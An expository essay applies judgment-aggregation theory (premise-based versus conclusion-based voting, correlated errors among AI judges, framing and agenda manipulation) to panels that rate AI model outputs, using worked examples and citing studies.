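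Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare the two procedures by a weighted sum of their error rates, with weight w on wrong acceptances and 1 − w on wrong rejections. They measure wrong acceptances on outputs with a single fault, which are the hardest to catch. If the two kinds of error count equally, or wrong rejections count for more, the premise-based procedure is better for every odd panel size and every level of competence above one half. With three raters, the conclusion-based procedure is better only when w exceeds p, the probability that a rater is right. For raters who are right 70% of the time, this means a wrong acceptance must count more than 7/3 times as much as a wrong rejection. In larger panels, w must be higher still.

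These weights apply to error rates and don't account for how often the panel sees each kind of output. If nine outputs in ten are good on both counts and the tenth has one fault, the panel has nine times as many chances to reject a good output as to accept a bad one. The three raters should then vote on the conclusion only if a wrong acceptance is more than 21 times as bad as a wrong rejection. For a model that rarely makes mistakes, the conclusion-based procedure is better only if accepting a mistake does far more harm than rejecting a good output.

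Alabert and Farré also propose a compromise they call the path-by-path rule. The panel accepts an output if the raters who accept both premises outnumber those who deny the first and those who deny the second, counted separately. Suppose that of seven raters, three accept both premises, two accept only accuracy and two accept only autonomy. The conclusion-based procedure rejects the output by four votes to three, but the path-by-path rule accepts it, because the three raters who accept both premises outnumber the two who deny accuracy and the two who deny autonomy. This rule is stricter than the premise-based procedure and more lenient than the conclusion-based one, although with three or five raters it always gives the same result as the conclusion-based procedure. Its accuracy also falls between theirs when the two errors count equally.

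### What happens as the panel grows

More raters do not help both procedures equally. The table shows how often panels of different sizes accept an output that is good on both counts, according to Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas. The premise-based figure comes first in each cell.

| Each rater's accuracy on each sub-question | 3 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 52% / 38% | 72% / 30% | over 99% / 6% |
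| 70% | 61% / 49% | 85% / 47% | over 99% / 42% |
| 75% | 71% / 59% | 93% / 66% | over 99% / 90% |

The jury theorem applies to each sub-question in the premise-based procedure because every rater is right more often than not. Under the conclusion-based procedure, larger panels recognize good outputs more often only if rater accuracy is above the 71% threshold. Below it, they reject more good outputs, and a very large panel rejects almost all of them. The acceptance rate falls slowly when accuracy is just below the threshold, and at 70% a panel of 1,001 would still accept 26% of good outputs.

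A panel that votes on the conclusion looks excellent if it is tested only on bad outputs. Eleven raters with 70% accuracy catch 99% of outputs with a single fault by voting on the conclusion, compared with 93% by voting on the premises. But the conclusion-based panel does this partly by rejecting most outputs. List compares a large panel of this kind to a diagnostic test that nearly always gives the same result. With 101 members, the premise-based procedure also catches almost every fault, so its greater leniency lets through almost no additional faulty outputs.

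Both procedures reject good outputs more often when the rubric is longer. If an output must meet five criteria and each of three raters is right 70% of the time on each criterion, a flawless output passes 30% of the time under the premise-based procedure and 8% of the time under the conclusion-based one. Adding raters can fix this under the premise-based procedure, but the conclusion-based procedure needs more accurate raters, because a rater must be right more than about 87% of the time on each criterion to pass a flawless output more than half the time.

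The pattern reverses when one merit is enough for acceptance, as when a panel accepts a proof if either of its two arguments works. Voting on the conclusion is then more lenient, and a large panel of moderately competent raters will almost always accept a proof in which both arguments fail.

### Being right for the right reasons

A panel can correctly reject an output for the wrong reasons. If advice contains a false figure but respects the user's autonomy, and the panel finds it accurate but pushy, the verdict is correct but both findings are wrong. The developer will then change the tone and leave the false figure in place. Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish reaching the correct verdict for any reason from reaching it for the right reasons, which requires a correct answer to every sub-question.

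The premise-based procedure gets both sub-questions right with probability M(p)², whatever the true answers are. For three raters at 70%, that is 61%. The panel rejects an output with two faults more often, 95% of the time, because it can miss one fault and still reject the output for the other. It can accept a good output only by getting both premises right.

The conclusion-based procedure produces no findings on the premises, so Bovens and Rabinowicz ask how often a majority of the raters are each right about both premises. The probability is M(p²), or 49% in the example. By this standard the premise-based procedure never does worse, because whenever a majority of raters are right about both premises, a majority is right about each one. A majority can also be right about each premise when no majority is right about both, since the two majorities may consist of different people.

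Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, consider this comparison unfair because it counts the conclusion-based panel as wrong whenever no complete set of answers has an absolute majority, even if the correct set has the most support. They instead have raters vote on complete sets of answers, with the most popular set winning and one designated rater breaking ties. For three raters who are each right 70% of the time on each sub-question, this raises the chance of getting everything right from 49% to 57%, compared with 61% when the panel votes on each sub-question separately.

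They then prove a much more general result. For any number of premises and any connecting rule that derives the verdict from the premises alone, the premise-based procedure is the best "unbiased" procedure for getting every answer right. A procedure is unbiased if it treats yes and no symmetrically. For example, if every rater switched their answer on accuracy, the panel's answer on accuracy would switch too, and its other findings would stay the same.

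The proof shows that an unbiased procedure is equally reliable whatever the correct answers are, so it is enough to find the best procedure when all combinations of answers are equally likely in advance. The best choice there is the combination that the raters' answers support most strongly. Because the raters' answers are independent and equally reliable, this combination matches the majority on every sub-question.

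Hartmann and Sprenger's result depends on several assumptions:

- The premises are logically independent, so that any combination of answers to them is possible.
- Every rater is equally competent, better than chance, and no better at spotting true premises than false ones.
- All judgments are independent, both between raters and between one rater's answers to different premises.

Equal competence is an odd assumption for a panel of specialists. Suppose a pharmacist is right about doses 95% of the time and two other raters are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right only 82% of the time, so the panel would do better to let the pharmacist answer dose questions alone. This is an argument against giving every rater an equal vote on every part, not against splitting the evaluation.

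Unbiasedness also excludes some sensible procedures. A safety reviewer may want to treat an output as dangerous if one rater in three says it is, or to account for a certain kind of error being very rare. Either policy treats yes and no differently, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem is also about getting the reasons right as well as the conclusion, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier figures in which the conclusion-based procedure catches more bad outputs, since many of those catches rest on mistaken reasons. Hartmann and Sprenger add that voting on complete sets of answers is often only slightly less reliable, and that a premise-based panel can reach a set of findings that hardly any of its members hold.

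### Faults that raters notice but cannot locate

So far, raters have worked out their overall verdicts from their answers to the sub-questions. Sometimes the overall verdict is easier to get right than the sub-questions. List gives the example of a board deciding whether a space shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. An expert may be able to tell that something is wrong without knowing which component is faulty. A reviewer reading an AI agent's account of a long task could similarly be fairly sure that a result is too good to be true but unable to find the step where the agent went wrong.

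Suppose one of a system's five components is faulty. Each of three experts has a 60% chance of noticing that there is a fault, and each one who notices is equally likely to blame any of the five components. If the experts vote on whether the whole system is safe (the conclusion-based procedure), a majority says it is unsafe 65% of the time. If they vote on each component separately (the premise-based procedure), they declare the system unsafe only 20% of the time, because at least two of them must blame the same component. With 101 experts, the conclusion-based procedure detects the fault about 98% of the time and the premise-based procedure almost never does.

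List concludes that a panel should vote on whichever questions its members are more likely than not to get right. To apply this, an overseer has to measure raters' accuracy on the overall question as well as on its parts, using outputs whose quality is already known. The overseer should measure accuracy separately for good and bad outputs, because a rater who looks accurate on average may be poor at recognizing one kind.

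### Correlated errors among AI judges

The biggest gains in these calculations come from adding raters whose mistakes are independent. Panels of AI judges fall well short of this. A standard way to measure the shortfall is to take the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors and calculate an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the correlation ρ between judges rises from zero to one, the effective number of independent votes from n judges falls from n to one. For any ρ above zero, adding judges can't raise that number past 1/ρ.

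For the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39 on the main test. At that level, adding more judges of the same kind could never give the panel more than the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, but the real panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Apart from one unstable method, more elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap on any of the four datasets.

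More capable judges seem to make more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Their majority was right 93% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone, whereas with independent errors it would have been right about 98% of the time. On a set of comparisons about safety, the average judge in this group agreed with the reference answers 71% of the time and the majority only 68%.

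Frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. The three strongest judges together still did better, at 93%, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker judges' errors.

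The effective number of votes is a rough guide, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority will be. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check product labels for online shops, reports that 21 judge configurations were worth only 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still outperformed every member. A low correlation between judges can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues relabelled examples so that a biased subgroup of judges was wrong together, the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the panel's majority decisions became less reliable.

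Human raters may be more independent than AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that panels of people were worth roughly twice as many effective votes as the AI panel on the same questions. But that estimate comes from drawing answers at random from a large pool without tracking who gave each one, so it could miss people who tend to make the same mistakes.

Correlated errors lower accuracy and also change how the two procedures compare. Suppose that on each sub-question there is a 40% chance that all raters give the same answer for some shared reason, and that otherwise they judge independently. Each rater is still right 70% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to the figure for the nine judges. The premise-based procedure then accepts at most about 77% of outputs that are good on both counts, however large the panel. With a very large panel, the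 conclusion-based procedure accepts 41% of them, compared with almost none if the raters were independent. Either procedure accepts about 11% of outputs with one fault. The premise-based procedure keeps its advantage for large panels, but the advantage is much smaller than the jury theorem implies.

These correlations are between different raters answering the same question. Bovens and Rabinowicz's model also assumes that each rater's errors on the two sub-questions are independent. But a rater who misunderstands the user's request may well misjudge both whether an answer is accurate and whether it respects the user's wishes. List points out that if such errors always coincide, the rater is as accurate on the overall question as on each sub-question, so a larger panel makes the conclusion-based procedure more accurate too.

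## What each procedure respects when raters disagree about values

We can calculate raters' accuracy only on sub-questions that have correct answers. When raters A and B disagree about whether the care-home advice respects the user's autonomy, an overseer can't look up which of them is wrong. Even if such questions have correct answers, the overseer can't use them to measure how often raters are right. The choice of procedure then needs another justification, such as what the panel owes its members and the people its verdicts affect.

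List's paper on public reason describes two opposed views of how a group should make decisions. On the *minimal liberal account*, which favours the conclusion-based procedure, the group should decide only what to do, and its members' reasons should remain private. On the *comprehensive deliberative account*, which favours the premise-based procedure, the group should also give reasons for its decisions and decide those reasons collectively.

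### Reasons that outsiders can challenge

Pettit defends shared reasons as a protection against arbitrary power. On Pettit's republican view, people are free when no one can interfere in their lives arbitrarily. Governments can't avoid interfering, so citizens must be able to learn the reasons for a decision, dispute them and expect a fair hearing. Pettit extends this requirement to workplaces, community organisations and families. An AI developer's review panel has less power than a government, but its verdicts also affect people who had no vote, including the users who receive the answers.

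A group is open to challenge in this way only if it is bound by the reasons it gives. Suppose the care-home panel votes on the premises and accepts the advice as accurate and respectful. If a critic then shows that the cost figure is wrong, the panel should withdraw its approval. If the panel instead votes only on the overall verdict and rejects the advice, a developer who wants to appeal must find out which rater objected to what and persuade each of those raters individually.

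Appeal courts partly work like this, because judges publish their own opinions. Pettit still prefers the group as a whole to be answerable, because it outlasts its members and often has too many of them to question individually. The second reason matters little for a panel of three, which can publish each rater's reasons, but it matters more for a rating project with thousands of contributors.

Pettit also objects that when a group votes on conclusions, the result depends on both how many members support each reason and how far those majorities overlap. The care-home advice, for instance, would have passed if the same two raters had supported both accuracy and autonomy. Pettit thinks the overlap is irrelevant to whether the reasons justify the decision. A defender of the conclusion-based procedure could answer that the overlap shows how many people find the advice acceptable as a whole, which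 is what the panel wanted to know.

Pettit also argues that people who vote only on a conclusion can more easily hide a prejudice, and that they may not bother to consider the other questions once they have found one decisive fault.

### Decisions that must fit together over time

A panel that meets regularly also has to keep its decisions consistent. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the example of a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it considers whether to spend more on other things. One member wants to cut other spending to fund defence, another wants to cut defence to fund other spending, and the third wants to raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member has a workable budget, but majority voting on each question leads the party to increase both kinds of spending without raising taxes.

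The same thing could happen to a panel that sets rules for answers about medicines. Suppose it votes to keep a limit on their length, then to require a list of serious side effects, and then to require full instructions for taking the drug. Each rater may have wanted only two of these rules, and any two are compatible. But the list and the instructions together exceed the length limit, so a model trained to follow all three rules will always break at least one.

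Pettit concludes that a group with a purpose must usually let its earlier decisions settle later questions, as the premise-based procedure does. It can occasionally withdraw an earlier commitment, but no one will take it seriously if it withdraws commitments whenever a new vote conflicts with them. He gives the same answer to the objection that people rarely agree on which considerations matter. He accepts that a group can make a single decision without such agreement, but its decisions accumulate, and sooner or later some of them imply an answer to a new question.

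### Agreement without shared reasons

The conclusion-based procedure lets people act together when they agree on what to do but not on why. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for help tracking a former partner's phone, and three raters all think it should refuse. One objects to the invasion of privacy, another fears violence, and the third thinks tracking would feed an obsession that is harming the user. Each considers the other two grounds too weak to justify a refusal. Refusal wins unanimously if they vote on the verdict. But if they vote on whether each ground is sufficient, each fails two to one, and under the premise-based procedure the assistant should help.

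It would be strange to require raters to agree on why the refusal was right before accepting it. People with different religious or philosophical convictions can often agree about particular cases without agreeing about principles. Counting overall verdicts takes account of everything each rater considers important, including things the rubric's author left out, and respects the rater's view of how much each consideration matters.

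Keeping reasons private protects raters who would rather not put a religious conviction to a vote or explain it to an employer. But it also protects raters who mark answers down for using a dialect they dislike. Whether privacy is an advantage therefore depends partly on how much the overseer trusts the raters.

### An output that every rater rejects

The hardest case for the premise-based procedure is accepting an output that no rater would accept. Suppose a user wants help replying to a sister who has asked to borrow money again. The draft must be honest, be kind to the sister, and leave the decision to the user.

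| | Honest? | Kind? | Leaves the decision to the user? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rater 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (0–3) |

With only two criteria, the raters can't all reject an output if each criterion has majority support. If every rater objects to at least one of the two, at least half the panel must object to the same one, so it can't get a majority. With K criteria, a share 1 − 1/K of the raters can support each criterion while all of them reject the output. That share is two-thirds for three criteria and 95% for twenty.

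Pettit discusses a case with this pattern, in which the employees of the worker-owned company must also decide whether they can bear the loss of pay. All three oppose the sacrifice, but the premise-based procedure approves it. Pettit takes the case as evidence that a group can have judgments distinct from those of its members. His view explains how the group can approve the sacrifice, but the employees could still fairly ask why they should give up pay for a plan that none of them supports.

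A better defence is to question how much unanimity is worth. According to the *Pareto principle*, if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, the society should prefer it too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that this ignores whether people share the reasons for their preference. Mongin calls agreement without shared reasons *spurious unanimity* and argues that a society is wrong to treat it as binding. A memorial article, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. At least one of them must be mistaken, so their agreement is a poor reason to fight.

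The raters unanimously reject the draft, but only in a similarly weak sense, because each rejects it for a reason the other two think is mistaken. If the panel had to explain the rejection to the developer, no explanation that named a fault would get a majority.

The comparison with war is imperfect. Two enemies can't both win, but a draft can be dishonest, unkind and pushy at once, so all three raters could be right about the fault they found. They may also be applying different standards of honesty, kindness and autonomy, in which case discussion may have no mistake to correct. Discounting the raters' unanimity would remove a reason to reject the draft, but it wouldn't give the panel a reason to accept it. To accept the draft, the panel must hold that it is honest, kind and respectful of the user's choice, which no rater believes.

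How much the unanimous rejection matters may depend on whom the raters represent. If they represent the users who will receive such drafts, accepting the draft means giving people something that each of them would find fault with. If they are applying a published policy for the developer, the developer can reasonably ask which part the draft violated, and no majority of raters would name the same part.

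Pettit considers a related case in which the premise-based procedure seems to give the wrong result. A court must grant a retrial if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds the first fault, another finds the second, and the third finds neither, so both grounds fail even though two of the three judges favour a retrial. Pettit thinks that the court should probably grant one, and suggests several ways to do so while still answering for its reasons:

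- The judges can treat the majority for a retrial as more compelling than the votes on the grounds, and revise one of those votes.
- They can decide that there was only ever one question, which is whether the trial had either fault.
- If wrongly denying a retrial is the worse error, they can dismiss a ground only when they reject it unanimously.

All three would also block the draft to the sister, but each has a drawback. Revising a vote means telling the developer about a fault that most of the panel doesn't see. Treating the criteria as one question amounts to voting on the conclusion, so the panel loses the specific reasons that made the premise-based procedure attractive. If one objection is enough to fail a criterion, the draft fails all three criteria, and the developer must satisfy the strictest rater on each.

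### Agreement on the parts and disagreement about the rule

The raters so far have disagreed about the criteria, but raters can also agree on every criterion and disagree about the connecting rule. Suppose a user whose dog has died asks whether a vet could have caught the illness sooner. The assistant gently replies that vets almost never catch it early, though they do in about one case in five. All three raters find the reply kind but slightly inaccurate. Rater 1 rejects it, believing that an assistant should not say false things. Raters 2 and 3 accept it because they think kindness to a grieving person outweighs a small inaccuracy.

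Pooling the raters' answers to the sub-questions doesn't resolve their disagreement, because those answers are already unanimous. Under the premise-based procedure, the verdict depends on the rule for combining them. If the rule requires both kindness and accuracy, the reply fails, although two of the three raters would accept it. Whoever wrote the rule has decided the only question on which the panel disagreed. The conclusion-based procedure lets each rater apply their own rule, and the reply passes by two votes to one. But the panel hasn't adopted either rule, so the next such reply may fail if two of the raters judging it are like rater 1.

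Whether to prefer the official rule depends on who had the right to set it. Judges have a duty to apply the law even when they would have written it differently. If a developer has publicly promised that its assistant will never mislead users, raters 2 and 3 are in a similar position, and counting their overall verdicts would let them quietly change the promise. But if someone on the rubric team joined two criteria with "and" without considering cases like this one, the raters may have a better claim to decide the trade-off themselves.

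The panel could also vote on the rule, but the rule would then be another sub-question, and the original problem could recur. Suppose rater 3 decides that the sentence about vets is a fair simplification but now agrees with rater 1 that any inaccuracy is disqualifying.

| | Is the reply inaccurate? | Is any inaccuracy disqualifying? | Reject the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
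| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) |

The majority now holds that the reply is inaccurate and that any inaccuracy is disqualifying, but it doesn't want to reject the reply.

### Combining values and combining people

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish two operations that are easy to confuse when raters disagree about values. *Moral aggregation* combines the considerations that bear on a decision, such as kindness and accuracy, into one evaluation. *Social aggregation* combines the judgments or preferences of different people.

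They illustrate moral aggregation with a system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous image of a naked child in the Vietnam War. Removing the post counts as favourable on protecting children, neutral on the photograph's being in the public domain, and unfavourable on preserving history. Keeping it counts as unfavourable on the first and favourable on the other two. These assessments stay the same throughout, but the result depends on the rule that combines them:

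| Rule | Remove the post | Keep the post |
|---|---|---|
| Count the favourable factors | 1 | 2 |
| Use only the factor judged decisive for each option | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| Permit an option with at least two favourable factors | Not permitted | Permitted |
| Let any unfavourable factor veto an option | Not permitted | Not permitted |

Under the second rule, the decisive factor is history for removing the post and child protection for keeping it. Under the last rule, neither option is permitted, but the post must either stay up or come down. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that in such cases a system might choose the least objectionable option, ask a person or postpone the decision. The post stays up while the decision is postponed, so postponing isn't neutral here.

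The premise-based procedure first combines the raters' verdicts on each criterion, then combines the results into an overall verdict. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each rater weighs the criteria to reach an overall verdict, and the procedure then combines those verdicts. A rater's view of how kindness should trade off against accuracy therefore affects the result only under the conclusion-based procedure, unless the panel also votes on the rule for combining the criteria.

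Baum and Slavkovik argue that when developers train a model on many people's judgments, as they sometimes do in the hope of avoiding difficult moral questions, they only move those questions, often to a place where they are harder to see. Someone still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent their views and which procedure to use. For example, the choice between premises and conclusions, which may look like a technical detail, determines whether the raters or whoever wrote the rubric makes the trade-offs.

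An overseer who can't decide between connecting rules could instead assign each one a probability. Baum and Slavkovik describe a general method for this, which gives an option a the value

U(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c), summed over every possible context c and moral view v.

Here v(a, c) is the value that the view v assigns to the option in that context, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that both the context and the view are the right ones. Suppose the context is known and the overseer is 60% confident that kindness can make up for a small inaccuracy. On that view, the gentle reply about the dog is worth 0.8 and a blunter, fully accurate reply is worth 0.5. On the strict view, they are worth 0.1 and 0.7. The gentle reply's expected value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 and the blunt one's is 0.58, so the overseer should prefer the blunt reply even though the more probable view favours the gentle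 one. This method requires scores that mean the same thing under both views, and some basis for the 60%. If the overseer gets that figure by polling raters, the method still uses social aggregation, but at a different step.

Some decisions may not require pooling people's judgments. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a *liberalism* condition, based on work by the economist Amartya Sen, which leaves certain matters to the individual concerned. If someone wants their own phone to block images of nudity, a majority of other users has no obvious right to overrule them. Similarly, if a user has told an assistant to be blunt about bad news, a panel's view on whether kindness outweighs accuracy may be irrelevant.

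### Which procedure people prefer

Experiments have found no strong or stable preference for either procedure. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, Bonnefon (2007) gave 1,092 people a scenario in which seven company administrators must decide whether an employee fits a position that requires someone young and trilingual. Four think the employee is young and four think the employee is trilingual, but only two think both. Participants rated the two voting procedures on a five-point scale, from definitely preferring one to definitely preferring the other.

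Some participants read that the position was highly sought after, and others that nobody wanted it. For some, the second requirement was strong management experience instead of three languages, which made it harder for one person to meet both requirements. The table shows the share of each group that preferred voting on each criterion separately.

| | Coveted position | Unwanted position |
|---|---|---|
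| Young and trilingual | 50% | 35% |
| Young and experienced | 52% | 42% |

The other 65% of participants include those who chose the middle of the scale, so not all of them preferred a vote on the conclusion. Voting on the criteria gives the employee the position, and participants liked that procedure more when the position was desirable. They also tended to find a single vote on the conclusion simpler. Perceived simplicity explained about 16% of the variation in their preferences, compared with 1.5% for the desirability of the position and 0.5% for how easily the requirements went together.

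Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, then tested whether the same person would switch procedures when the wording changed. The 260 participants saw seven experts' judgments of whether an employee was competent and motivated, in the same voting pattern as before. After two short unrelated tasks, they saw the same table with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" in place of the positive words. The share choosing the result of voting on each criterion fell from 61% with the positive wording to 45% with the negative wording. Another 244 people judged a version in which either quality was enough, and the share choosing the result of a vote on the conclusion fell from 57% to 44%.

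In each case, the change of wording moved people towards the procedure more favourable to the employee. Bonnefon suggests that people may worry more about wrongly answering "no" when asked whether someone is competent, and about wrongly answering "yes" when asked whether someone is incompetent. Participants always saw the positive version first, so the order could have contributed to the difference, although Bonnefon thinks this is unlikely.

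These results suggest that an overseer can't settle the choice of procedure just by asking raters which one seems fairer, since their answer may depend on whether the example describes merits or faults. If a panel chooses its procedure after seeing the votes, members may also favour whichever gives the outcome they find more comfortable.

Bonnefon's participants were judging other people's votes, so they had no views of their own at stake, and the questions concerned an employee's qualifications rather than contested values. Bonnefon also summarises earlier research that is closer to the situation of a rater who loses a vote. Mock juries that discussed the facts before the verdict worked more thoroughly and were more satisfied with their deliberation than juries that started from the verdict. In an experiment by Tatsuya Kameda, people whose judgment had lost agreed more with the group's decision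 if the group had discussed the elements of the case separately. Both findings concern how a group discusses a case, so a panel could get these benefits by discussing an output criterion by criterion, even if it then votes only on the overall verdict.

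## How the choice of sub-questions and strategic answers change the result

Under the premise-based procedure, the care-home panel accepts the advice because one majority finds it accurate (p) and another finds that it respects the user's autonomy (q). But "p and q" is logically equivalent to "p and (p ↔ q)", where p ↔ q is true when p and q are both true or both false. The panel could instead vote on p and p ↔ q, and the answers would still settle whether the advice is acceptable.

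| | p | q | p ↔ q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) | No (1–2) |

A vote on p and q leads to acceptance. A vote on p and p ↔ q leads to rejection, because the panel finds that the advice is accurate and that only one of the two claims is true, which implies that the advice fails to respect autonomy. A vote on q and p ↔ q also leads to rejection, but because the panel's answers imply that the advice is inaccurate. The raters hold the same views throughout, yet the panel's complete views match A's in the first case, B's in the second and C's in the third.

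### More natural examples

Few people would ask whether accuracy and respect for autonomy are either both present or both absent. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) gives a more natural example, based on the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. An imaginary committee of three decides whether to move the parliament and the government. One member would move both, another only the parliament, and the third only the government. If the committee votes on each institution, both move. But the real parliament also considered a motion to keep the two together. If the committee votes on that motion and on moving the parliament, the motion fails, the parliament goes to Berlin and the government stays in Bonn. Cariani and colleagues see no reason to treat any two of these three questions as more basic than the third.

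Something similar can happen with a rubric for factual answers. Suppose an answer passes if it is correct and stated firmly. Under one rubric, raters judge whether the answer is correct and whether it is firm. Under another, they judge whether it is correct and whether its confidence is appropriate, meaning firm if the answer is right and hedged if it is wrong. One rater thinks the answer is correct and firm, another thinks it is correct but hedged, and a third thinks it is firm but wrong. The answer passes under the first rubric and fails under the second.

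The choice of questions can also matter when the original questions produce no conflict. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) describes a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. One member expects growth and inflation, another expects neither, and the third expects growth without inflation. A direct vote on inflation fails by two to one. The chair instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies inflation. Two members answer yes to each question, and the two majority answers together imply that prices will rise.

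If the board had rejected growth, the chair's questions would have left inflation undecided. An earlier paper, *Judgment aggregation* (Dietrich, 2006), shows how to avoid this with the same device as in the care-home table. The chair can ask whether the propositions about growth and inflation are either both true or both false, which also passes by two to one. Dietrich calls this *logical agenda manipulation*. The *agenda* is the list of propositions on which a panel votes, and the manipulation is "logical" because the old and new agendas settle the same propositions.

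With three raters and two sub-questions, the choice between equivalent pairs of questions matters exactly when each rater holds a different combination of views. It can then change the overall verdict if one of them answers yes to both. If all four combinations are equally likely for every rater, the choice can change the verdict in 28% of cases. That is about three times the 9% that List's model gives for a conflict between the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. The choice of questions may therefore have made a difference even when an overseer finds that the two procedures agree.

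### What it would take to stop an agenda setter

Dietrich's 2006 paper describes three conditions that would protect a panel from manipulation by whoever sets its agenda. Each requires the panel's verdict on certain propositions to depend only on which raters accept those propositions.

| Condition | Where it applies | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Every proposition on the agenda, such as "the advice is accurate" | Reversing a verdict by adding or removing other questions |
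| Independence on states of the world | Every complete description, such as "accurate but pushy" | Reversing a verdict by substituting an equivalent agenda |
| Strong independence | Every proposition that the panel's answers settle, whether or not it is on the agenda | Reversing a verdict by any change of agenda |

These protections assume that raters keep the same views whatever the agenda, that the panel's answers are always complete and consistent, and that the voting rule for a proposition doesn't depend on what else is on the agenda. Strong independence also requires that the voting rules never make a proposition harder to accept because more raters support it or because it claims less.

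Dietrich then proves that any procedure that satisfies independence on states of the world is either a dictatorship or gives the same answer whatever the raters think. The proof assumes that the agenda contains at least two propositions that are not trivially related, and that the procedure must give a complete and consistent answer for every profile. Strong independence is more demanding and leads to the same result. In the care-home case, the four possible descriptions of the advice are "both", "only accurate", "only respectful" and "neither". None gets more than one vote out of three, so majority voting on the descriptions rejects all four, although one of them must be true.

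Cariani and colleagues instead require a procedure to give equivalent results for all equivalent sets of questions. For the care-home panel, a procedure that also treats the raters equally has only one possible result. Reframing the questions can swap the views of A, B and C, so the procedure has no basis for choosing any of the three. It must choose the remaining description, that the advice is both inaccurate and pushy, which none of the raters believes. If a panel has up to six raters and at least three sub-questions, no procedure can treat raters equally, be unaffected by framing and always give complete answers.

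A panel can avoid depending on framing if it leaves some cases undecided. For example, it could adopt the most common complete set of answers among its raters, but in the care-home case this produces a three-way tie and no decision.

### Restricting independence to the premises

Like List, Dietrich thinks that a panel's verdict on a conclusion should be able to depend on the premises, so he proposes requiring independence only for the premises. If the premises are *logically independent*, meaning that every combination of answers to them is possible, the premise-based procedure never contradicts itself. If they also settle everything else on the agenda and the number of raters is odd, majority voting on the premises is the only procedure that meets the following conditions:

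- It gives complete and consistent answers for every profile.
- It treats raters equally.
- It uses the same voting rule for every premise and its negation.
- It never turns against a premise because a rater has switched to supporting it.

This result justifies the premise-based procedure once the panel has its premises, but it doesn't determine which premises to use. Accuracy and respect for autonomy are logically independent, and so are accuracy and the claim that a response has either both properties or neither. The theorem supports a majority vote on either pair, and Dietrich leaves the choice of premises open.

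Even logical independence can be hard to achieve in a long rubric. The three rules for answers about medicines were not logically independent, because no answer could follow all of them. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) shows that it is computationally hard in general to check whether the premise-based procedure is always consistent for a given agenda.

For some evaluations, there is a practical reason to prefer one set of premises. A rater can check accuracy and autonomy separately, but can't tell whether both are satisfied or both are violated without judging each one. If raters are independently right 70% of the time on each of p and q, they are right about p ↔ q only 58% of the time, because they must judge both parts correctly or both incorrectly. A panel of three then gets both p and q right 61% of the time by voting on them directly, but only 54% of the time by voting on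 p and p ↔ q. Overseers should therefore prefer questions that raters can judge directly and separately. This argument assumes that the questions have correct answers, so it helps less with choices like the one between Bonn and Berlin.

### What counts as a premise

*The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2007) defines a premise as any proposition that the group decides without regard to its verdicts on other propositions. Premises therefore don't have to be the simplest statements in an evaluation. Suppose a group must decide whether smoking is harmful, whether it should be banned in public places if it is harmful, and whether it should be banned there. The natural premises are the claim about harm and the "if" statement, although the "if" statement is more complex than the conclusion. Under this definition, a connecting rule can be a premise if the panel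 votes on it.

They then ask which procedures decide each premise separately and also respect unanimity on every proposition, including the overall verdict. The answer depends on how the premises are connected. For panels of three or more, only a dictatorship over the premises can do this and always give complete, consistent answers if all three of these conditions hold:

- Some minimally inconsistent set of propositions contains at least three premises.
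- Some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when an even number of its premises are replaced by their negations.
- A chain of inferences, with other propositions as background assumptions, leads from any premise to any other.

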